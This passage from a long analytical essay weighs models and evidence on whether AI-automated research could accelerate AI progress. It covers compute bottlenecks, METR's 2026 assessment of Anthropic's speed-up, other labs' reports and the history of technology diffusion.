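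The way Chan and colleagues add up the time puts two months back, bringing the total to 17 months. They sum the doublings one by one, each taking 76% as long as the one before, which in effect holds the pace steady within each doubling. They also count nine doublings, although about 8.5 would be enough.

The λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but λ is supposed to account for duplicated work, so it should not exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that such values are unrealistic, but say the data constrain the ratio of λ to β better than either number. But the timing depends on the difference between λ and β. If both were half as large, *r* would be the same and the formula would give 30 months instead of 15. So even someone who trusts the estimate of *r* should not put much weight on the date.

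### The time round the loop

If *r* stays above 1, the model's growth rate becomes infinite in a finite time. In the worked example, 1/*g* reaches zero after 2.7 years, at which point efficiency is also infinite. Nobody expects this, and researchers usually say that some physical limit will stop the process first. Ord found a problem that arises much earlier.

The equations treat improvement as continuous, as if each gain immediately helped to produce the next. But a person or an AI has to design each change, train a model with it and put that model to work. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If it can never fall below some minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit into any given period. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so the total stays finite.

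For runaway growth, the generation time has to shrink quickly towards zero. If the first generation takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months and so on, infinitely many generations fit into four years. But if they take one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time has no limit, so growth never becomes infinite.

The largest training runs can take three months or more. In the worked example, the pace goes from tenfold to infinite in 3.3 months, hardly longer than one such run. With the figures that Chan and colleagues use, it takes less than two months. The equations must fail before the pace becomes infinite, because AI would have to benefit from models that nobody had finished training.

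The next table shows how much difference the wait could make. It uses the same λ, β and starting pace, but in the last column AI's research labour increases only once every three months, when a new model is ready.

| Years since AI took over research | Efficiency if it keeps tripling yearly | If AI uses each gain at once | If AI uses gains every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
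| 2 | 9 | 52 | 17 |
| 2.5 | 16 | 1,700 | 61 |
| 3 | 27 | infinite from year 2.7 | 370 |
| 3.5 | 47 | – | 6,800 |
| 4 | 81 | – | 1.5 million |

The wait postpones the 1,000-fold gain from about 2.5 years to a little over three. Progress still accelerates, with efficiency rising more than 200-fold in the last six months of the table. Ord's argument rules out the infinite curve, but with a three-month loop, frontier AI could still get far ahead of ordinary life. Ord warns that even without an explosion, a tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year.

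Companies might shorten the loop by continuing to improve an existing model after its main training, or by using more efficient algorithms to train an equally good model in less time. Some loops take only seconds, as when an AI rewrites the tools and instructions it works with. Ord expects these quick loops to stop producing gains fairly soon unless the underlying model also changes. He thinks growth during an explosion might accelerate until the loop can't get much shorter, then continue at a high but steady rate, and finally level off.

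### Can thinking replace computing power?

Better software gives a company more AI researchers but no more chips for their experiments. If every new idea needs a large test, the extra researchers will mostly wait for chips.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) looks for evidence in how AI companies spent their money. It uses 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, of staff, wages, and the amount and price of computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

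Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, Jones and Tonetti's measure of how easily one input can make up for another. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of computing power eventually limits research, but if it is above 1, it does not. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over the period they studied. If companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, then computing power is probably a good substitute for employees.

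Their main estimate of σ was 2.58, which would mean that AI researchers could largely make up for a lack of chips. They then changed one assumption, counting only the experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Because those models keep growing, each such experiment has become more expensive even as computing got cheaper. Better algorithms don't increase the number of these experiments, since they stretch the computing power for experiments and for training equally. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

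Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it fixes in advance the number of near-frontier experiments, one of the two inputs the estimate is supposed to compare. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently.

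It therefore matters a great deal whether small experiments predict what will work in large models. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson reports research suggesting that they often don't. In that research, the algorithmic improvements that helped most at scale were roughly the ones that took the most computing power to find and confirm. But researchers already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI might learn to do so better.

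Even if thinking can't fully replace computing power, software progress could still speed up a lot before reaching a limit. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.83 and finds that unlimited AI labour would then make software progress about 30 times as fast. The ceiling depends heavily on σ. If labour and computing each account for half of research costs, a σ of 0.5 would allow only a doubling.

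One commenter argued that the ratio of labour to computing power in AI research has already varied by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard bottleneck. Davidson found this a fairly compelling objection to the simple formula, but less so if the experiments that matter are those near the frontier.

### A loop that fizzles can still open a gap

Ho and Whitfill also tried an intermediate assumption, with σ equal to 1. More AI labour then always helps, but each increase helps less because computing power stays fixed. They estimated that computing accounts for about two thirds of the value of AI research, which leaves a third for labour. Under this assumption, their paper-based estimates of *r* shrink to a third, from 1.2–1.9 to about 0.4–0.6. All of them are below 1, so progress eventually slows.

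Even if progress slows in the long run, there could be a large burst first, because handing research over to AI would add a huge amount of labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level without costing more to run than today's systems, a single leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ.

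Suppose the handover multiplies research labour by 1,000 all at once, λ is still 1, β is still 2/3, and labour gets a third of the weight. The pace of progress jumps tenfold on the first day, because 10 is the cube root of 1,000, then falls back to its old level over about 2.5 years. In that time software becomes 1,000 times as efficient. This is the same gain as in the accelerating example, but the fastest progress comes at the beginning.

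A real handover would be more gradual, and λ is probably below 1, so this burst is too sudden and too large. Still, it shows why the debate over whether *r* exceeds 1 can mislead anyone interested in the gap. If *r* is below 1, progress will eventually slow down, but the frontier's lead over ordinary life might grow by years before then.

### How many researchers can work at once

Going from thousands of researchers to millions helps only if the new ones have something different to do. In the standard model, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks this is implausible. For example, engineers trying to double a factory's productivity couldn't do it in ten minutes, however many of them there were, because they would have to find improvements, put them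 in place and test them, probably several times over.

AI research has similar limits. Some of the calculations in a training run have to be done in sequence, so beyond a certain point more chips allow more runs at once but don't finish any single run sooner. Researchers also have to divide up the work and learn from one another's results. Copies of the same AI tend to have the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

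A new copy of an AI can start with all the knowledge of existing copies, and copies can share code and experimental records without years of training. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. After that, the number can rise only as fast as coordination tools improve. Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents is an early example.

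If these tools improve as fast as the supply of AI labour, the standard model's conclusions hold. If they improve more slowly than the labour supply but faster than AI technology as a whole, progress explodes later than the model predicts. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured which case applies. An *r* above 1 therefore no longer guarantees an explosion, although an *r* below 1 still prevents one in all three cases.

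### Data

More efficient software also doesn't provide more facts about the world. Chan and colleagues expect internet text to fall short of what AI needs after 2028, even if progress gets no faster. People may struggle to produce useful examples for AI that is better than they are.

Companies train models in mathematics and programming by letting them try many solutions and learn from the ones that pass a check. AI research partly suits this approach, because an AI can change a training method, run it and see whether the resulting model improves. Biology suits it much less because its experiments are slow.

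The loop could therefore produce a system that is superb at AI research and ordinary at much else. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "narrow" abilities, which help with AI research, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. If only narrow abilities accelerated, progress would look dramatic inside a laboratory and on many benchmarks, but the result would not be superintelligence. The part of the gap that matters to a hospital or a school would be much smaller than the laboratory's figures implied.

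### Tasks that AI can't yet do

The worked example starts from the day AI can do all of AI research. Before then, people still do some of the tasks, and those tasks can delay the rest.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this earlier period. AI improves by becoming able to do a larger share of research tasks (capability) and by doing more work per chip on the tasks it can already do (efficiency). An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, companies get more copies of an AI that still can't do the remaining tasks. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If only capability improves, the same number of copies must cover more tasks.

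Capability and efficiency improvements each have their own *r*, and both have to exceed 1. Tadepalli estimated capability returns at 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. He based this on METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI completes half the time. He estimated efficiency returns at only 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew all his inputs at random from their ranges, 49% of the draws led to an explosion.

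The odds depend mostly on how fast efficiency is improving now. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten, so the 49% mainly reflects how little anyone outside the companies knows. That figure is probably too high as an overall probability, because Tadepalli leaves out the possibility that a shortage of computing power for experiments or training stops the explosion.

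Tom Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI's present contribution to research is enough for progress to speed up without more people or chips. They calculated that for this to happen, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports about their own speed, they estimated that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising lately. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and his coauthor Parker Whitfill called this calibration "very loose". They also wrote that the evidence for any one bottleneck was not overwhelming and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

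People may not remain an obstacle if AI keeps taking over new tasks. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several fields of research that help one another, so that better software, for instance, also speeds up work on chips. Higher economic output then pays for more research in all of them. In the model, growth explodes if these loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In one simulation, AI fully automates software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth still becomes infinite within six years. Tasks that AI can't do don't change the result if their number shrinks fast enough.

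This is evidence for an explosion in general, but much weaker evidence for one in software alone. Part of the loop in Davidson and colleagues runs through the wider economy, so some of ordinary life would change along with the frontier. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds that each loop, taken separately, could sustain acceleration. It gives about 50% for software alone, about 65% for a loop in which AI designs better chips, and about 80% for one in which it also produces more of them. The loop most likely to work has to wait for factories. The software loop is the least likely of the three to work, but it would leave ordinary life furthest behind.

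### What would settle it

Ho and Whitfill think that we have learned most of what we can from statistics on past research, and that experiments would now teach us more. One experiment could measure how much of the progress in software comes from better data. Researchers would train old algorithms on new data and new algorithms on old data, then compare the results. If data explains most of the gains, an explosion becomes less likely, unless AI can produce good data for itself.

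Another experiment would test whether labour can replace computing power. A company could randomly assign its researchers different computing budgets and measure how much less those with small budgets discover. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials on this question, which would avoid the guesses in their historical data. A related experiment would try improvements that work in small models in ever larger ones. If most of them carried over, AI researchers could do much of their work with little computing power, and the more optimistic of Whitfill and Wu's estimates would be more believable.

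To measure how well AI agents do research in parallel, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger teams of them the same problem for the same length of time. They could, for example, try to train NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. At some team size, additional agents would mostly repeat what others had done. Researchers could then see whether better coordination tools raise that size. The fixed time limit matters because a team that works longer also runs into harder problems, and the resulting slowdown would look like poor teamwork.

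Only the companies can do the most informative versions of these tests, because checking whether an idea works at the largest scale takes enough computing power for a frontier training run, which few other organisations have. Companies could also settle a good deal by publishing figures they probably already hold. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the laboratories, how research budgets divide between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Knowing the efficiency growth rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's result, more than all his other inputs combined.

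Better measurements might still not give a clear answer. Near the threshold of 1, a tiny difference in returns separates growth that takes off from growth that fades, and Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency is 1.07. Ord also shows that returns above 1 over some period can't prove that an explosion is under way, because they may change later. He recommends watching whether returns are rising or falling and how far companies could still shorten the loop, so he suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, especially for a model's initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows.

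## How much AI speeds up AI research today

Companies hold many of the figures that outside researchers want, and Anthropic let METR work inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and examine some of them. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. This is the strongest public evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, but outsiders can't check most of what persuaded METR.

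### METR inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, reports that METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models and relied on the company's own scores for them.

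Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Instead, evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic kept the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers.

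METR was able to describe in general terms what was missing, including details of possible bottlenecks and estimates of algorithmic progress. Those estimates are among the figures that Cunningham and colleagues most wanted companies to publish.

Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

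### How solid is "twice as fast"?

METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the METR team thought the company was now improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If adoption lags by at least a year, each year at the faster pace widens the gap between frontier AI and ordinary life by 0.9 years of progress at the earlier pace. The gap would become very wide only if the faster pace lasted for many years or kept increasing.

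The interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't cover METR's choices about which models to include and how to convert test results into a scale. For example, the size of a recent gain depends on how much harder the newest tasks are than the older ones. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

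When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case 1.9 might still be right for Anthropic.

METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, so it could include models never released to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its larger model, Mythos, and that the underlying pace did not change.

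Whether progress jumped once or sped up matters because a faster pace would keep widening the gap, not just widen it once. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace also fits well. On this fit, AI research has still sped up, but by less than METR's headline figure suggests.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

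METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI caused most of the speed-up by October 2026, perhaps 80% of it. If the overall pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times.

Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now they tried many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal Slack polls, employees voting with emoji estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

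AI was mostly helping people do research. It could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, whose extrapolation from Anthropic's data on automating its research has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Most of the details are redacted, so outsiders have little means of judging how strong a test METR's evidence provided of that conclusion. The 80% figure is even harder to assess, because METR could not publish much of its reasoning and called the estimate substantially uncertain.

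### Anthropic's own threshold

The estimate has practical consequences because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic crosses this threshold when it sees or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI, rather than more computing power, is a plausible cause.

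In April 2026 Anthropic said it was "well short" of such a doubling. In its public risk report that August, it said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

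METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

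METR had already found weaknesses in Anthropic's evidence in May, when it reviewed the company's February risk report. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but found that the report had not shown this. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

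By the time METR published its assessment, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks the company has already crossed it. That is plausible, but METR's result doesn't quite establish it. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI helped, whereas METR used the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, which it warned may have been unusually slow. Progress could therefore be twice as fast as METR's baseline but less than twice as fast as the policy's.

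### From more code to more research

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity rather than quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code means for research. His simplest model assumes that AI helps only with coding:

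researcher uplift = (increase in code output)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8, meaning each researcher achieves in a day what previously took 2.8 days.

AI's overall uplift to research is between 2.75 and 2.91, and it barely depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking and planning. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will spend less time on it and much more on everything else, so AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast for total code output to rise eightfold. If code is a good substitute, researchers will spend most of their day on it, so AI needs to make coding only about five times as fast.

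The quality of the code is a bigger problem. AI may use more lines to do the same job, and people may ask it for tools they would never have bothered to write. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa found that correcting for this by a factor of 1.83, and allowing for AI helping more with unimportant code, would reduce the uplift to about two. He settled on about 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate, not counting any help with other kinds of work.

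When AI writes more code, people also have more code to review. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared how work changed at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. AI agents made programmers more productive, but software output rose by less. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. Most of these firms don't do frontier AI research, but Anthropic's engineers also have to review what Claude writes.

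### What a doubling would require

Cotra estimated that researchers would have to work perhaps ten times faster for overall progress to double, which is far above Kwa's 2.5.

Overall progress means growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. AI research mainly improves the algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for the total to grow twice as fast:

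speed-up of algorithmic progress = 1 + (*k* − 1)/*s*

Here *k* is the speed-up of overall progress and *s* is the share of earlier progress that came from algorithms. If overall progress doubled in speed, the result is 3 when that share was half and 2.5 when it was two thirds. Cotra widened the range to between 2 and 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain. Using METR's figure of 1.9 and crediting AI with 80% of the acceleration gives 2.1 to 2.4, towards the lower end of Cotra's range.

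This step is fairly safe, since METR found that growth in training compute had not sped up. But it assumes that index scores track effective compute. If a change in training improves benchmark scores much more than other abilities, the calculation will overstate how much faster algorithms are improving.

Cotra then estimated how much more labour it would take to speed up algorithmic progress. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so making them work twice as fast doesn't double the number of useful discoveries. She assumed that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally and that more of one can partly make up for less of the other. On these assumptions, if computing power for experiments keeps growing as before, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times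 as much labour.

This is the weakest step, because the answer depends heavily on the weight given to labour. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses 0.55 instead of 0.5, which changes the range to 3.5 to 7.4. Ho and Whitfill's weight of about a third would make it 8 to 27. If labour were an even poorer substitute for experiments, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, even unlimited extra labour might not be enough.

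The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra thought the uplift needed to maintain the new pace had already risen from between four and nine to perhaps ten.

Suppose, using the previous section's numbers, that algorithmic efficiency normally triples every year, β is 2/3, and AI has doubled the pace for six months. The algorithms are then 1.7 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, which makes further progress 1.4 times as hard. Because of the square root, labour has to double again to maintain the faster pace, so the necessary uplift rises from 4 to about 8. If AI has tripled the pace instead, the necessary uplift rises from 9 to about 39.

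Cotra noted that her estimate of ten was surprisingly close to the 12 from Anthropic's polls. But the match is weak support, because other reasonable assumptions would have made her estimate four or almost 40. Polls about people's own work also count tasks that do little for research. Kwa's estimate is lower partly because it covers an earlier period and only coding, but these differences may not explain the whole fourfold gap. AI may also be responsible for less of the speed-up than METR thought.

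Cotra compares an uplift of ten to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. This would achieve more than having ten times as many staff, because ten people working for a day would get less done than one person working for ten days. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

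If Anthropic's research has become twice as fast, research at other companies with similar models should be somewhat faster too. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

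OpenAI's researchers used coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and were writing code faster and running more experiments. The company thought AI was meaningfully speeding up research, but expected overall progress to increase less than coding speed and the number of experiments had. People still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

OpenAI published a second set of figures in November. Agents completed 79% of the training-run checks that researchers gave them, according to Udinmwen, and some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of agent computing a day. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argued that the figures should make people doubt METR's conclusion. Use of coding agents had risen about tenfold since July and code per person had also risen greatly, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped rising.

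One would expect this if researchers were short of computing power rather than code. Still, the number of experiments is a poor measure of progress, because AI could help people choose better experiments or run larger ones. The comparison also assumes that OpenAI uses AI in its research about as effectively as Anthropic does.

Google DeepMind reported a smaller effect. Its October 2026 safety report for *Gemini 4 Argon* found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. AI automated some of the work, but people remained involved. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

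Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, later seemed to contradict this. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026).

Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI to keep progressing at its old speed. AI would then account for much of the latest gains without making progress any faster than before. Google's use of AI may also have changed between the two statements.

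A moderate speed-up would also be easy to miss. The table applies Cotra's first two steps in reverse, assuming that half of earlier progress came from algorithms and that labour and computing power matter equally. It doesn't account for new ideas getting harder to find, which would make the effects smaller.

| Labour uplift | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Speed-up of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
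| 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

If AI made Google's researchers twice as fast, overall progress would speed up by only about 20%. METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so data of this kind could easily fail to show a 20% change. The companies' reports are therefore consistent with AI helping researchers everywhere, but considerably more at Anthropic. They are also consistent with a smaller speed-up at Anthropic, closer to the 1.4 METR found when it included all developers.

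### Can people judge their own speed-up?

Several of these figures rely on people's impressions of their own work, which can be badly wrong. In a METR trial from early 2025, experienced open-source developers did randomly chosen tasks with AI tools and the rest without them. They thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

The developers overestimated AI's effect on their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff did the same in the Slack polls, their real speed-up would be about 8x instead of 12x. But nobody knows whether the same correction applies. Kwa attributes part of the 2025 error to inexperience with AI, and Anthropic's staff are experienced with it, so their error could be smaller. It could also be larger, because it is much harder to imagine doing a month's work without AI than a single task.

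METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but it didn't produce a reliable estimate of the speedup. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain that many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would tend to underestimate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered. Some participants ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

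The 2025 result is therefore a good reason to distrust polls, but it is not a reliable measure of how much AI helps now. The refusals suggest that developers value the tools far more than they used to, though this again relies on their own judgement.

Automatic tests can overstate how useful AI is, whereas a strict trial can understate it. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, a collection of its shorter studies, found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes by AI agents that passed a popular benchmark's tests. This is a reason for caution about the index in METR's assessment, which also relies on tasks that are easy to score.

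Counting discoveries avoids both problems because it measures results instead of impressions or test scores. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate. This method doesn't require a company's permission, but it misses much of the progress in AI research because companies keep many of their best training methods secret. A rise in mathematical discoveries might also reflect better AI without making the next model arrive any sooner.

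### Naam's case against runaway progress

The technology writer Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve itself but doubts that this will become a runaway process. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimated in September that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He argued that each further step takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI merely to keep up their present pace.

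Cunningham and colleagues also thought the loop was too weak, but by their figures it would need to be only about 1.7 times as strong. The two results come from different models and rough data, so the size of the shortfall is very uncertain.

Naam also thought there was no sign of acceleration yet. METR's assessment, published six weeks later, is evidence against that claim. It is much weaker evidence on whether the loop can sustain itself, because AI could double the pace of research once and then not raise it again.

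In November 2026, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared forecasts of AI's abilities with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He measured these abilities by the longest task, in the time a person would need, that AI can complete with 80% reliability. An extrapolation from benchmarks put this at 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. Naam calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts he examined had predicted.

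The high standard of reliability explains part of the difference from OpenAI's more impressive results. OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time on tasks of two to four hours, but such agents may succeed 80% of the time only on very short tasks. Naam responds to several other objections, including that some of the internal tasks may be impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. He can't properly test whether Anthropic is far ahead, because it hasn't released comparable data.

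His figures are strong evidence that AI cannot yet run most research projects by itself. They are weaker evidence against METR's estimate, because an agent that needs frequent checking can still save a researcher a lot of time. METR attributes most of AI's contribution at Anthropic so far to this kind of help.

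## How fast people, firms and industries take up new AI abilities

If Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast as it used to, people, firms and industries have more to catch up with each year. Past technologies give some idea of what causes the lag in adoption.

### Why electricity took so long to change factories

In *Computer and Dynamo*, the Stanford economist Paul David tried to explain why productivity grew so slowly while computers improved so rapidly. He compared the computer with the dynamo, which generates electric power, because electricity had also taken decades to raise productivity. In 1900, two decades after the invention of the light bulb, only 3% of homes had electric lighting. Electric motors then supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

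*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that for about three decades, the output American manufacturers got from a given amount of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year, or at most about 35% in total. In the 1920s it grew by 76%. Yet electricity already supplied just over half of factory power in 1919, before the surge began.

In an older factory, a steam engine or water wheel turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion to the machines. Many owners who switched to electricity kept this arrangement and used electric motors to turn sections of the shafts. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor. Because the walls no longer had to support heavy shafts, owners could put up lighter, single-storey buildings. They could also place the machines in the order the work required. Materials moved through the plant faster,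 and owners could alter one department without shutting down the rest.

All this worked best in a new factory, and for years it didn't pay to replace an old one that still ran. Electricity also stayed fairly expensive until the First World War. By the 1920s industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. The main reason was the end of mass immigration from Europe, which had nothing to do with electricity, but the higher wages made saving labour more valuable. Firms could also easily raise money for new plants.

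The dates are therefore a poor guide to when AI will raise productivity. The more useful lesson is that half of factory power could be electric with little gain in productivity, because most owners had not yet rebuilt their factories around the new motors.

### How long other technologies took

Electricity was not unusually slow to spread. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimates the lag between invention and adoption for 15 technologies across 166 countries. The average lag was 47 years and the median was 35. The version published in 2010 puts the average at 45.

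These estimates come from the shape of each country's usage curve, not from records of first use. Use tends to rise steeply soon after a technology arrives and then more slowly, so a curve that is still bending sharply suggests a recent arrival. This method dates US adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813, 25 years after the first US steamboat patent, and Nigerian adoption to 1959. Comin and Hobijn set aside about a third of their 1,278 estimates, mostly because the estimated adoption date was more than 10 years before the technology's invention.

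The lag has shrunk for two centuries. On average, countries took 4.3 years less to adopt a technology invented a decade later. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) extended the work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. The table gives some of the results.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag across countries (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
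| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

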